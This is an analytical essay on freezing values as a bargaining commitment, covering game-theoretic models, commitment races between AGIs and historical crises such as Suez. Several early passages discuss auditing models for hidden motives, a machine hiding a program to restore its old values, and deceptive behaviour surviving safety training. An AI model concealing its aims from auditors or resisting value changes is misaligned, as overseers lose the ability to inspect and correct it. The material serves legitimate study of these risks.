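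In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small add-on that makes a model describe behaviour it has learned. An investigator with the add-on succeeded in 59% of runs on the same benchmark. The next-best tool in their comparison reached 53%, though Sheshadri and colleagues' own figure of 58% would reduce the lead to one percentage point. On a rebuilt version of the 2025 model, the add-on got the model to describe 16 of 52 behaviours, including one it had generalised to without direct training. But the model never stated the aim behind them, which was to get high scores from the reward model.

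In *WaXup*, Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026) found that add-ons like this are fragile when the model being examined was trained differently from the models used to train the add-on. Blending models to create extra training examples raised the rate of correct descriptions on AuditBench by 4.7 percentage points.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a more direct attempt to read a motive. One copy of a model translates another copy's internal activity into English, and a third tries to reconstruct the activity from the translation, as a check on its accuracy. An auditor using this method without access to the training data found a model's hidden motivation in 12–15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% using other tools. Anthropic warns that the translations sometimes contain invented details.

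All these figures come from models that researchers altered on purpose. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found in *How to train your model organism* that the alteration can damage a model's general abilities, which affects how well some tools work. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) adds that nobody knows whether success with implanted behaviours carries over to ones that arise naturally. In bargaining, this doubt matters less for the frozen value, which would also have been implanted on purpose, than for the original aims it is supposed to have replaced.

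An agent that wants its rival to find a frozen value would help him look for it. It could hand over its training data and leave out any training against confessing. But the rival also needs to know that there is no other aim behind the value, and *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* lists knowing whether an audit has found everything among the main challenges for audits. Older aims may be especially hard to find. When a behaviour was already present in the model on which Shenoy and colleagues built their add-on, the model reported it in 8–10% of answers, compared with 22–26% when they introduced the same behaviour afterwards.

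The rival needs reliable evidence as well as a good guess. If only 10% of angry responders in the ultimatum game are sincere, a proposer should offer $40 because of a test result only if the test reports loathing at least about six times as often in sincere responders as in pretenders. A test that recognises 59% of the sincere could therefore misjudge at most about 10% of the pretenders. An investigator with ten guesses falls far short of that standard. Shenoy and colleagues measured false reports in one experiment, on models that deliberately underperform. Their add-on reported underperformance in 33% of answers from two such models and in 16% from comparable models that didn't underperform deliberately, a ratio of only about two. More questions would help if the errors varied from answer to answer, but not if the same models kept giving the same false report.

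These methods all require a model that auditors can question thousands of times, copy or modify. Auditors can't do this to a president or a trade negotiator, so a rival has to judge a person's values by conduct and appearance. But even a model can be fully inspected only if the rival is given a copy, which he can also use to practise bargaining against it.

### The switch that the agent doesn't know about

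Suppose the inspection convinces the rival that the value is there. The value also has some tendency to persist, since Bostrom's reason for keeping one's goals applies equally to a new goal.

A machine could get around this by hiding, before it changes its values, a program that will restore the old ones later. After the change it would be sincere and would pass any test of sincerity, because it would neither want the old values back nor know that they were coming. In the story that opens Miller and colleagues' paper, the changed machine realises that its earlier self had a motive to do this and might also have given it false memories. It uses much computing power searching for the hidden program, and briefly considers destroying itself to be safe. The computing power needed for such searches makes changing one's values less attractive, as does the distrust that remains afterwards.

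How long the new value must last depends on the bargain. In a single ultimatum game, the responder's loathing only has to last until she answers the proposer. A blackmailer can come back next year, so an aversion to giving in has to last much longer. An ally has the most reason to worry, because he depends on the new value for as long as the alliance lasts.

Researchers can already train models with something like a hidden switch. In one of Boëlle and colleagues' experiments, small models behaved like fans of a topic, such as Star Wars, only when a prompt began with a particular phrase. After training on 4,660 of these models, an add-on could identify the topics of 100 others with near-perfect scores. This is good evidence that inspectors can find a dormant behaviour when they have thousands of similar examples to learn from, but a rival searching an unfamiliar machine for one switch would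 not have those examples.

### How durable trained values are

A value may be safe from the machine that holds it and still not be safe from the machine's owner. Wang and colleagues use a simple formula to mix a model's weights before and after training:

new weights = (1 − *q*) × original weights + *q* × trained weights.

At *q* = 1 the model has the full trained behaviour, and at *q* = 0 it is the original model. Intermediate values produce test models that keep more of their general abilities. But anyone who has both sets of weights could also lower *q* to weaken or remove a supposedly frozen value, without any further training. To make the value permanent, the owner would have to destroy every copy of the original weights and convince the rival that none remained. The owner could not do this for a model built on publicly available weights.

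Evidence on whether trained behaviour survives further training is mixed. Sheshadri and colleagues implanted hidden behaviours in models, then trained the models again not to confess to them. The models still showed the behaviours more strongly than the original model did, but the second round of training included examples of those behaviours, so it wasn't really an attempt to remove them. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues reported the more worrying result that deceptive behaviour in language models persisted through safety training.

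A frozen value would face a harder test than either of these if a determined rival, or an owner who regretted the freeze, got hold of the weights and tried to train it away. A behaviour that survives ordinary training might not survive that. For an AI system, permanence probably depends more on who controls the weights than on how deeply training has fixed the value.

### Testing each change by earlier values

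A machine can also lose its original goal openly, through a series of changes it agrees to. Miller and colleagues' paperclip machine did so when it gave a thumbtack machine's goal equal weight with its own, and both machines then gave in to a third that detested paperclips. Suppose war with the third machine would leave 40 paperclips and 40 thumbtacks, while peace on its terms would leave no paperclips and 200 thumbtacks. Under the paperclip machine's new values, war is worth 40 and peace is worth 100, so it agrees to peace, though under its original values war would be worth 40 and peace nothing.

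Miller and colleagues suggest that every time a machine changes its values, it might add their safeguard, an aversion to later changes that are worse by its earlier values. It would then accept a new change only if the change was an improvement by every utility function the machine had ever had. The paperclip machine would have refused the third machine's terms. If the third machine could have seen this in advance, it might not have made the threat.

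Allies distrust a machine that consults only its original values, because it will stop valuing thumbtacks as soon as doing so would produce more paperclips. It is much less likely to stop if it consults all its values, including the current mixture. But the machine's veto then hurts the ally, because war leaves the ally with 40 thumbtacks instead of the 200 it could have had.

Every change also adds another test, so a machine with a long history of changes might become unable to adapt to anything. Miller and colleagues suggest that the machine could limit how many such restrictions its later selves may add. Its original values give it a reason to do so, since a machine that can't adapt may make fewer paperclips.

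### Cancelling by mutual consent

Permanence does the most harm when a threat has failed. If the raider has attacked despite the agent's taste for revenge, retaliation will leave the agent worse off by 10 and the raider by 50. By the agent's original values, both would gain from calling it off. Two parties to a contract could tear it up, but an agent that has frozen a taste for revenge no longer wants to call off the retaliation. It would have to arrange any way out beforehand, such as a lock on the value that opens only when both sides agree.

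A lock like this works well for promises. The stranger who drives Parfit's man home won't agree to cancel the reward unless he gets something better, so the promise is as strong as it was without the lock. The lock is nearly useless for threats. The target always wants the threat cancelled, so only the agent's consent is in doubt, and if someone with the agent's original values decides, he will consent. A raider who foresees this will attack, keep the 30 and wait for the threat to be cancelled.

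If the vengeful agent itself decides whether to cancel the retaliation, it will want payment. Suppose its taste for revenge is worth 15, so hitting back would leave it 5 better off by its changed values. If the two sides split the gain from cancelling equally, the raider pays 27.5, which is less than the 30 he took, so the raid is still profitable. On these numbers, the taste for revenge must be worth more than 20 to make raiding unprofitable, whereas anything above 10 was enough when nobody could cancel.

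There are still good reasons to make commitments reversible. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that AI systems' ability to commit themselves could prevent recourse in high-stakes situations and enable extortion and brinkmanship. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends cancellation periods for high-value commitments, so that people can contest or undo an agreement that someone has exploited, although they can do so only at human speed. A cancellation period suits a purchase, but if a threat has one, a raider may attack in the hope that the agent will reconsider.

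A narrower exception might do less harm. The agent could arrange for a neutral party to cancel the retaliation if that party finds that no raid took place. This would protect innocent people, and a real raider could get it cancelled only by making his attack look like a false alarm.

| Route to proof or permanence | What it requires | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Wasteful signals | A cost that pretenders won't pay | The cost uses up the gain |
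| Disclosed code | A readable statement of the agent's aims | Trained models have none, and disclosure can expose weaknesses |
| Audit of a trained model | Access to the model, and ideally its training data | Auditors miss aims and can't show that they found them all |
| A value that protects itself | An agent that wants to keep it | A hidden switch or an owner with the old weights restores the old values |
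| Testing changes by earlier values | A lasting aversion to changes that fail the test | Allies lose trust or suffer from the agent's vetoes |
| Cancelling by mutual consent | A lock arranged before the change | The target of a threat always consents |

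## What happens when both sides freeze

Freezing a value gets a bargainer better terms because the rival gives way. If the rival has frozen a value too, neither can give way. The two mineral-water firms made less money when both owners paid bonuses, but they still sold water. Two bargainers whose frozen demands add up to more than there is to share reach no deal and get only their disagreement outcome.

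Suppose two sides, A and B, have 100 units to divide and get nothing if they don't agree. Before they meet, each decides whether to freeze a preference that makes it refuse anything under 60. Each learns the other's choice only after making its own. Two flexible sides split the 100 equally, and a flexible side that meets a frozen one gives it 60 and takes 40. The table shows the results measured by each side's original values, with A's first.

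| | B stays flexible | B freezes |
|---|---|---|
| A stays flexible | 50, 50 | 40, 60 |
| A freezes | 60, 40 | 0, 0 |

As in Chicken, there are two equilibria in which one side gives way to the other, and two strangers in identical positions have no obvious way to settle on one of them. There is also an equilibrium in which both behave alike, each freezing with probability *p*. For a side to be willing to do either, freezing and staying flexible must earn it the same on average:

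60(1 − *p*) = 40*p* + 50(1 − *p*).

This gives *p* = 0.2. Each side then expects 48, and both freeze 4% of the time. The 20% could be the share of freezers in a large population, so no one has to choose at random. Freezers would do better than everyone else if their share were lower, so others would copy them, and they would do worse if it were higher.

Both sides would be better off if neither could freeze, though only by 2 units. The loss grows quickly with the size of the demand.

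| Frozen demand | Chance that each side freezes | Average result for each | Chance that both get nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 10% | 49.5 | 1% |
| 60 | 20% | 48 | 4% |
| 80 | 60% | 32 | 36% |
| 90 | 80% | 18 | 64% |

For a demand of *d*, each side freezes with probability (*d* − 50)/50 and has an expected payoff of *d*(100 − *d*)/50. Larger demands make freezing more common because a side that stays flexible gets less against a frozen rival. If the rival is frozen at 80, the flexible side gets only 20, so it risks little by freezing too.

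If the sides can choose their demands, they have no reason to stop at 60. When 20% of rivals freeze at 60 and the rest yield to anything, a side that freezes at 80 expects 64. In Rasmusen's *Back to Bargaining Basics* (2020), any increase in toughness raises the risk that talks break down, and the only equilibrium is an even split. In the example above, a flexible rival accepts 20 as readily as 40, so demanding more doesn't raise the risk of breakdown with that rival.

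A worse disagreement outcome makes conflict rarer. If war between two frozen sides gives each a payoff of −50, each side freezes only 10% of the time, war breaks out 1% of the time, and each side's expected payoff is 49. But this depends on both sides judging the risk correctly. If each thinks there is only a 5% chance that the other will freeze, both will freeze, and war will break out every time.

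### Commitments that may fail

The game assumes that an attempt to freeze always succeeds. Real commitments can fail, and economists have found that this can make them more tempting and more dangerous.

Crawford (1982) studied bargainers who announce demands and can later back down at a cost that only they know. According to the summary in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta, 2011), disagreement can occur in this model, and when a high cost of backing down is unlikely, every equilibrium includes some chance of disagreement.

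A simplified version of the 100-unit game suggests why. Suppose each side can demand 60, and a side that does so has a 10% chance of being unable to back down. Otherwise it can become flexible again without penalty. If both make the demand, each expects 49.5, although in 1% of cases both are stuck and get nothing. If only one makes it, the side that holds back expects 49, so neither wants to hold back. If the chance of getting stuck were 30%, a side facing a rival who demands 60 would expect 47 from holding back and only 45.5 from making the same demand. A small chance of getting stuck therefore encourages both sides to make the demand, because each expects the other to be able to retreat.

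In Ellingsen and Miettinen's (2008) model, attempts at commitment can fail at random, and each side can choose to wait. Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, report that this model has a single equilibrium, in which both sides try to commit to taking everything. *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*, which builds on the 2008 model, also describes such clashing attempts as possibly unavoidable.

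Neither side gains by backing out of this equilibrium. Suppose each attempt to commit has a 50% chance of success. If the rival's attempt succeeds, a side gets nothing whether or not it has committed itself. If the rival's attempt fails, a side gets 100 if it has committed itself and 50 if it hasn't. When the rival tries, then, trying brings 37.5 on average and holding back brings 25. Both sides therefore try, and a quarter of the time both succeed and get nothing. With a 90% chance of success, both would still try, and 81% of negotiations would fail.

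An attempt to freeze a value might fail in a similar way, for example because a person still cares about money or an AI system's owner has kept the original weights. If so, this unreliability would spare some rivals the consequences of a clash, but it would not be enough to stop them from trying to freeze their values.

Commitments can also wear off. *Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014) models bargainers who first commit to incompatible offers and then wait until one of the commitments decays. Faster decay makes the final terms more equal. If both sides freeze their values permanently, neither commitment decays, so waiting does not end the standoff.

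Larger groups have another way out that two rivals lack, which is to leave the stubborn member behind. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* compares voting rules for groups whose members can declare in advance that they will reject any proposal giving them less than a certain share. The model always has an inefficient equilibrium if agreement must be unanimous, but every equilibrium is efficient under any majority rule, presumably because a member who insists on too much can expect the others to form a majority without him.

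### Waiting for the other side to give in

A bargainer who only seems to have frozen a value may still cause a long delay. Abreu and Gul (2000), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, suppose that a few obstinate people each demand a fixed share and refuse anything less. Everyone else is flexible but can imitate them, and each side then waits for the other to give in.

Levin's 2006 lecture notes, also titled *Bargaining and Reputation*, give formulas for a simple case. Suppose both sides demand 60 of the 100 units, each has a 5% chance of being obstinate, and both value a unit received next year about 10% less than one received now.

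A flexible side can concede today and take 40. Waiting a year to concede loses it about 4, but it gains 20 if the other side concedes first. It is willing to wait only if the other side concedes at a rate of about 20% a year. The same is true for the other side, so in equilibrium both concede at that rate. Half of these disputes last longer than about 21 months. After 15 years, only obstinate sides are still holding out. In 0.25% of disputes both sides are obstinate, and they never agree.

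Permanent conflict is thus very rare, but delay causes substantial losses. A flexible side expects only 40 units, exactly what it would get by conceding at once and 10 fewer than it would get from an even split. It loses those 10 units because a few people may be obstinate, which gives everyone else a reason to imitate them.

If its rival can't distinguish it from an imitator, a side that really freezes at 60 does slightly worse than a flexible side that imitates it. It usually gets 60 only after a long wait, and sometimes it gets nothing, so its average payoff is worth about 39.6 today. It would do much better if it could prove that it was frozen, since a flexible rival would then concede immediately.

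Abreu and Gul find that delay disappears as the chance of obstinacy approaches zero, even though a 5% chance causes disputes lasting years. This is partly because of the demands each side chooses. Suppose one side demands 50, the other demands 60, and each has a 5% chance of being obstinate. The side demanding 60 must then concede immediately about 45% of the time. If the chance of obstinacy is one in a million, that side concedes immediately about 94% of the time.

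The greedier side is weaker because it offers its rival less, so the rival loses less by waiting and can hold out even if the greedier side concedes less often. So when obstinacy is very rare and people can imitate many kinds of obstinate person, a reputation for insisting on a moderate demand is more useful than one for insisting on an extreme one. As the chance of obstinacy approaches zero, two equally patient sides come close to splitting the sum equally, and otherwise the more patient side gets more.

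A technology for freezing values would move bargainers away from that limit, because more of them would really be obstinate. If both sides froze at 60, they would be like the 0.25% who never agree, however long they wait.

### The race to commit first

In these models, the sides understand the game before they choose. Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) asks in *The Commitment Races problem* what happens if they can also choose how long to think. A side that is still thinking may discover that its rival has already committed.

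Kokotajlo considers agents that judge actions entirely by their expected consequences. They don't care how a situation arose, so they will give in to a credible threat even if the other party created it maliciously, unless they are worried enough about their reputations. They will also make threats whenever they expect the victim to give in without retaliating. He calls such agents both bullies and cowards. When two of them meet, the one that commits itself first can largely control what the other does.

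Committing first gives an agent an advantage only if its rival learns of the commitment before making its own, so timing is just a rough guide to who has the advantage. An agent that binds itself on Monday gains nothing over a rival that binds itself on Friday without knowing about the first commitment.

Thinking longer would improve an agent's commitment, but it would also give a rival time to commit first. The agents would do better as a group if they all learned more before binding themselves, yet each has a reason to bind itself early. This is the commitment race, and it can lead even a clever agent to make a crude commitment.

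Kokotajlo's main example involves two AGIs that think briefly about game theory and then alter themselves to resist and severely punish bullying. Neither intends to exploit anyone, but they have adopted different definitions of bullying. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the deal that makes the product of the two sides' gains as large as possible. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same proportion of the most it could have gained. When the AGIs meet many years later, they are locked into all-out war.

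Two respectable definitions of fairness can conflict. Suppose A and B must share 100 units of water, and B has no use for more than 50. The Nash solution gives each of them 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each the same fraction of the most it could use, in this case two-thirds, so A gets about 67 and B about 33. If B has frozen the first definition and A the second, each regards the offer the other considers fair as bullying and punishes it. Either definition would have prevented this conflict if both sides had adopted it.

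Kokotajlo considers the objection that such threats and fights are fairly rare among people. He replies that an AGI could make devastating commitments much more easily, by altering its code, and could more easily make others believe them. It might also be harder to retaliate against and less worried about its reputation. He mentions a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her sweets but, luckily for them, couldn't make the threat binding.

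The point about credibility is less certain than the others. Auditors currently struggle to identify the aims of trained models, so AI systems may be able to change their values long before they can prove the change. That would make races less rewarding but not necessarily safer, because two systems could freeze incompatible demands without seeing each other's. Kokotajlo says he isn't certain the problem is a big one.

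### Two locked demands

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, gave a similar example in an April 2026 research agenda. Two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a contested resource. Each AI can verify the other's demand only after a delay, so both may lock in 60% before either finds out. The Center counts changes to an agent's values as commitments, so freezing a value could produce the same result.

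In the 100-unit game, shortening the delay without eliminating it can make matters worse. Suppose that when both sides try to freeze at 60, there is some chance that one finishes first and the other notices in time to stop and take 40. Each side is equally likely to finish first.

| Chance of noticing in time | Chance that each side tries to freeze | Chance that both get nothing | Average result for each |
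|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 4% | 48 |
| 50% | 40% | 8% | 46 |
| 80% | 100% | 20% | 40 |
| 90% | 100% | 10% | 45 |
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 50 |

Better verification makes each attempt to freeze safer, so the sides try more often. In this example, conflict becomes more common as the chance of noticing rises to 80%. Above that, both sides always try to freeze, so further improvements only reduce conflict.

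Another apparent solution is a revocable commitment, in which an AI demands 60% unless it verifies that the other has made an incompatible commitment. The Center points out that each AI may fear that its rival will exploit a revocable commitment by making a high demand, and so may prefer an unconditional one.

In the 100-unit game, a side with a revocable commitment gets 60 against a flexible rival, 50 against another revocable one and 40 against an unconditional one. A revocable commitment is never worse than flexibility, so both sides might as well make one. But an unconditional side then gets 60 against a revocable rival and nothing against another unconditional one. The payoffs are the same as in the original game, with revocable commitments in place of flexibility. Each side again makes an unconditional commitment 20% of the time, and conflict still occurs 4% of the time. The Center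 is more hopeful about safe Pareto improvements, which are changes in how parties bargain that leave all of them at least as well off, whatever their original strategies were.

### Refusing to reward the first to commit

Early commitment works only on rivals who give in to it. A side could therefore freeze a refusal to accept less than 50. It would reach a deal with flexible sides and with others like itself, but a rival frozen at 60 would get nothing from it.

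Freezing can stop being profitable even if only some bargainers refuse to accept less than half. If the rest are flexible, freezing at 60 stops being profitable once one in six refuses, because five-sixths of 60 is 50. Freezing at 80 stops being profitable once 37.5% refuse.

But refusing does not deter rivals who don't know about it in advance. A refuser who meets a side that has already frozen at 60 gives up 40, and the benefit goes mainly to other people, who will meet fewer such rivals in future. To benefit directly, the refuser has to make its refusal known before the other side commits, so it is again racing to commit first. Its rival may also have frozen a refusal to accept less than 60 because it considers 60 fair.

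Chlaß and Miettinen provide some evidence about how people behave when both sides can bind themselves. They had 288 students at a German university play versions of the ultimatum game for €12 over 16 rounds, with a new partner each time. If a pair failed to agree, the proposer got €2 and the responder nothing. In one version, both players could first make irrevocable commitments without seeing each other's.

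A selfish responder should have committed to taking €10, leaving the proposer with the €2 he would have got anyway, but no responder did. Most commitments were close to €6, and closer still when both players could commit than when only the responder could. By the late rounds, the players wasted almost none of the money, while players in an ordinary ultimatum game, without commitments, still lost a significant amount through refusals.

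The result suggests that commitment by both sides can be harmless, and even helpful, when people share an idea of fairness. It is weaker evidence about what happens when they don't. Even the €12 could have been divided fairly in two ways. Each player could have received €6, or the proposer could have received €7 and the responder €5, which would have split the gains from agreement equally. The students favoured €6 each. The two AGIs with different definitions of bullying had no shared idea of fairness, and the sums at stake would have been much larger.

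### Punishing excess demands only in part

If two sides honestly disagree about what is fair and each refuses anything less than what it considers its fair share, they waste much of what they could have gained from a deal. In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, Eliezer Yudkowsky suggests a compromise in which an agent accepts a bargain it thinks unfair only if the other party also does worse than it would have under the bargain the agent considers fair.

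Suppose your rival insists on 60 and you think 50 is fair. You could accept 40 on condition that 11 of its 60 units go to waste. It ends up with 49, so it gains nothing by insisting on 60, and you get 40 instead of nothing. In Yudkowsky's example, you think 12 each is fair, and the other agent thinks 11 for you and 13 for itself is fair. You settle on 10 for yourself and 11 for the other agent. You both get less than you would under either idea of fairness, but more than the 8 you would each get without cooperating.

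A commenter on the post proposed a less wasteful rule that gives each party the share the other considers fair for it. In the 100-unit case, you would get 40 and your rival 50. But other commenters noticed that a party would lose nothing by exaggerating its own claim, since this would reduce only the other party's share. The rule therefore needs some punishment for excessive claims to keep the parties honest.

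Partial punishment discourages freezing only if the sides that would otherwise yield also make excessive demands unprofitable. Suppose two sides that have both frozen at 60 agree on a milder outcome that leaves each with 20 instead of nothing, while flexible sides still yield to any demand. Freezing is now safer, so each side does it a third of the time instead of a fifth. They clash in 11% of cases. Limiting the damage of a clash therefore makes both sides worse off, with the average result falling from 48 to about 46.7.

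### Whether there is any hurry

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from April 2025, accepts that commitments are powerful but denies that agents must make them quickly. It considers artificial superintelligences (ASIs) in distant parts of the universe that can't communicate but can learn each other's commitments through simulation. An agent can therefore affect another merely by being predictable, which the post calls acausal influence.

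In this setting, an agent doesn't have to rush its thinking. It only has to commit itself before it simulates the other agent and sees that agent's commitment, and before its own deliberation has used so much computing power that others can no longer simulate it.

Both agents might still commit to demanding slightly too much, so the post adds partial punishment. Suppose each agent demands 51% of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, plus half a percentage point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. Each punishment triggers a smaller one, and both agents end up with 47%. Each therefore gets three points less than in an even split, because their demands overlapped by two points.

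Larger overlaps do much more damage. If both demanded 60%, the same rule would leave them with 20% each, and if both demanded two-thirds, they would have nothing. The method therefore depends on agents guessing nearly right about each other. According to the post, superintelligent agents would probably guess well, but it contains no proof that they would choose similar standards of fairness.

Its author soon became less confident. On 13 April, they still gave the solution a 75% chance of working, but worried that an agent might accidentally imagine another agent accurately enough to be influenced by it. On 16 April, they reported a potentially fatal flaw.

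The flaw concerns an agent that has turned itself into a "rock with an ultimatum", which can only insist on its demand. Refusing such an agent is meant to discourage others from becoming like it. But if it bound itself without considering how anyone would respond, no policy of refusal could have influenced it, and refusing now would only lose what it has offered. A sensible agent might therefore make an exception and yield to such rocks. If enough agents do so, binding oneself early and without thinking becomes a winning strategy again, at least for agents that don't know that it works.

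A commenter replied that the punishment is for the earlier decision to become a rock. If many unfair bargainers turned themselves into rocks and hid their reasons, others would learn to suspect every rock and refuse them all. The author thought this might better explain why races end fairly, but was now less certain that they do. The reply works only if a rock's maker foresees, at least roughly, that others will be suspicious, but the exception applies to rocks whose makers foresaw nothing. Its success therefore depends on how often agents bind themselves without knowing anything about how others will respond, and neither the commenter nor the author knew how often this happens.

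The claim that there is no hurry is also less convincing for rivals who live near each other. A distant superintelligence can postpone simulating its counterpart until it has finished thinking, but a state can't stop its neighbour from announcing a commitment tomorrow. A state that refused to listen would also miss warnings it needed to hear.

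## Evidence from leaders who could not back down

No government has yet edited its own preferences, so there is no direct historical test of strategic freezing. The nearest cases are leaders who had publicly threatened war and would suffer for retreating, leaders whose rivals thought them mad, and peoples who would not sell something at any price.

### Threats made in front of voters

The political scientist James Fearon gave the best-known account of how a leader can become unable to retreat. *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994) models a crisis as a waiting contest. For as long as it lasts, each leader can start a war, give in or raise the stakes further. Giving in exposes a leader to *audience costs*, the penalty that people at home impose for making a threat and not keeping it. The longer the quarrel has been in public view, the larger these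 costs are. The leader also loses whatever the dispute was about, but that loss is the same whether the leader concedes early or late.

Suppose a president is quarrelling with a neighbouring country over an island. He thinks a war, even allowing for the chance of winning, would leave him 10 worse off than giving up the island. He would therefore give it up, and a neighbour who knows this will wait for him to do so. Then he threatens war on television. If breaking his word would now hurt his re-election prospects enough to leave him 15 worse off, he would rather fight. He values the island the same as before, but he would lose more by retreating. The threat works like the house buyer's bet, with voters imposing the penalty.

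Fearon thought such threats could either show that a leader had been willing to fight all along, because a bluffer would be risking too much, or make a leader willing to fight who hadn't been before. If both leaders commit themselves in this second way before either learns how far the other will go, the result is a war over stakes that didn't justify one. He expected democracies to win more of their crises, since voters can remove a leader who bluffs. He also expected war to be more likely when a democracy confronts a dictatorship.

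In *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, Tomz (2007) used experiments in opinion surveys to test whether voters punish leaders for broken threats. Respondents disapproved of hypothetical leaders who threatened and then backed down, across a wide range of conditions. The effect remained when he took account of their views on the policy itself. When asked for their reasons, they tended to mention the leader's inconsistency, lost credibility and general incompetence.

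Tomz's experiment shows that audience costs can exist, but a threat is credible only if they exceed what the leader would lose by carrying it out. If a retreat would reduce his approval by 10 points and an unpopular war would reduce it by 15, he will still retreat. Trager's *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* makes this criticism. Its two survey experiments, on representative samples, measured a president's approval after every possible outcome of a crisis, including war.

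Public threats may also make the other side less willing to compromise. Trager's *A Preference for War* reports that a leader is sometimes most popular at home when the two sides divide the disputed good equally. But belligerent talk by the foreign leader makes compromise look like an imposition, which gives the domestic leader more incentive to go to war. In the 100-unit game, a side that loudly insists on 60 may make it impossible for a previously flexible rival to accept 40.

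### Why leaders keep a way out

Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, looked for audience costs in crises after 1945 and found hardly any. Their first explanation is that leaders don't want to be bound. They cite an earlier study of twentieth-century crises by Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, who found no threat that committed a leader to something he wasn't already committed to. Leaders who issued clear ultimatums had nearly always already decided to fight, and some wanted an excuse to attack. Warnings of unspecified "grave consequences" were much more common than clear ultimatums.

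Being vague lets a leader in a crisis frighten the other side and find out how much risk it will run before he commits himself. Snyder and Borghard argue that if leaders followed Schelling's advice and bound themselves first, there would be many more unnecessary wars.

A leader can back out of even a fairly clear threat. He can claim that the threat didn't quite cover what the opponent did, or that a concession elsewhere made action unnecessary. He can point to a token measure, such as a boycott of the opponent's Olympics, and say the threat was carried out. He can also cite new information, as the Reagan administration did when it dropped a threat against Nicaragua after learning that the Soviet Union wasn't sending MiG fighters there. Snyder and Borghard describe survey experiments by Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz in which audience costs shrank dramatically when the president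 could shape what the public heard, especially if he could cite new information.

A rival who can foresee these excuses has less reason to give way. By the same reasoning, an agent that has frozen a value and can't make excuses should be more credible than a president. But it gives up the chance to learn something before deciding whether to fight, which is what presidents seem to want most.

### Two threats that failed

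Since most threats are vague, Snyder and Borghard chose the crises that seemed most likely to support Fearon's theory. The clearest ultimatum came in the Suez crisis. Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, nationalised the canal in July 1956. In October, Israel invaded Egypt under a secret agreement with Britain and France, who then gave both armies 12 hours to withdraw ten miles from the canal. The two countries also demanded that Egypt let their troops occupy positions along it. Nasser refused. Britain and France bombed Egypt's airfields and landed a small force, but stopped within days when the United States threatened to cut off Britain's access to dollars.

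On Fearon's theory, the two prime ministers, Anthony Eden and Guy Mollet, should have suffered at home. Polls in Britain suggest otherwise:

| When | Question put to the British public | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1956 | Should Britain give Egypt an ultimatum and occupy the canal if it refuses? | 34% | 49% |
| 1–2 November | Was military action right? | 37% | 44% |
| 10–11 November | Do you agree with Eden's handling of the Middle East? | 53% | – |
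| December | Was it right to accept the cease-fire? | 53% | 34% |

The 34% in the last row are those who thought the operation should have continued. Eden resigned in January, citing his health, though some hawkish members of his party may have encouraged him to go. The Conservatives increased their majority at the next election. In France, satisfaction with Mollet rose from 29% before the crisis to 39% the following March. British critics mostly attacked Eden for using force at all or for lying to Parliament about the arrangement with Israel, and hardly anyone complained that he had failed to finish what he had threatened to do.

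The voters who would have had to punish Eden for backing down had never wanted him to use force, and Nasser seems to have noticed. According to one of his advisers, Nasser had planned to go into hiding and lead a guerrilla war, but changed his mind after seeing film of an antiwar rally in Trafalgar Square. Eden's accountability to voters made his threat less credible to Nasser.

Suez shows that voters may forgive a leader for abandoning an ultimatum, at least one they disliked. But Britain and France had already decided to seize the canal and wanted a pretext, so they had little reason to hope that Egypt would comply. The case therefore can't show whether a sincere attempt to extract concessions would have worked.

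Jimmy Carter did suffer politically over the Iran hostage crisis. After Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran in November 1979, he warned of grave consequences if they harmed the hostages or put them on trial. His approval rose from 32% to 61% within weeks, and most Americans opposed military solutions. By January, 58% thought he should have taken stronger action. By late March, 45% favoured doing whatever was necessary, including using force, and 44% were against it. Carter did not threaten force to get the hostages out until April. A rescue attempt failed, he did nothing further to carry out the threat, and he lost the November election to the more hawkish Ronald Reagan.

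Snyder and Borghard attribute Carter's unpopularity to the apparent weakness of his policy, because the public had turned against him before he made the threat he failed to carry out. The order of events supports them, although his vague warnings in November make it harder to separate the effect of the weak policy from that of the unkept threat. If they are right, it was the voters who sincerely held a fixed aim in this crisis, and their aim pushed Carter towards a military operation without getting him better terms from Iran.

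They find the same order of events in the 1898 confrontation between Britain and France at Fashoda on the Nile. When the British prime minister, Lord Salisbury, published his uncompromising diplomatic letters, which looked like a way of tying his own hands, the public was already incensed and hardliners in his cabinet were already pressing him. Salisbury himself would have been more flexible. Britain also had a much stronger navy, so the French had other reasons to withdraw.

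### The crises that never happened

A serious objection to drawing conclusions from failures like these is that a leader who knows voters will punish a broken threat will make threats only when he expects them to succeed. The political scientist Kenneth Schultz, whom Snyder and Borghard quote, concludes that the higher audience costs are, the less often anyone will observe them.

Suppose leaders make binding threats in 20 of 200 crises, and 18 of those threats succeed. A historian looking for punished leaders has two cases to study. The other 18 leave few traces, because a rival who gives in rarely explains why, and a binding threat that worked looks much like a powerful country getting its way. Snyder and Borghard surveyed American crises, and the United States took part in 54 during the period they studied. It usually had enough military power for rivals to believe its threats even when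 they weren't binding.

The 180 crises without binding threats are missing from the evidence for a different reason. Their leaders preferred to keep their options open, so we don't know what would have happened if they had bound themselves. Perhaps they were right that it would have gone badly. The 20 leaders who did bind themselves probably had unusually good prospects, so their success rate would overstate what the others could have expected.

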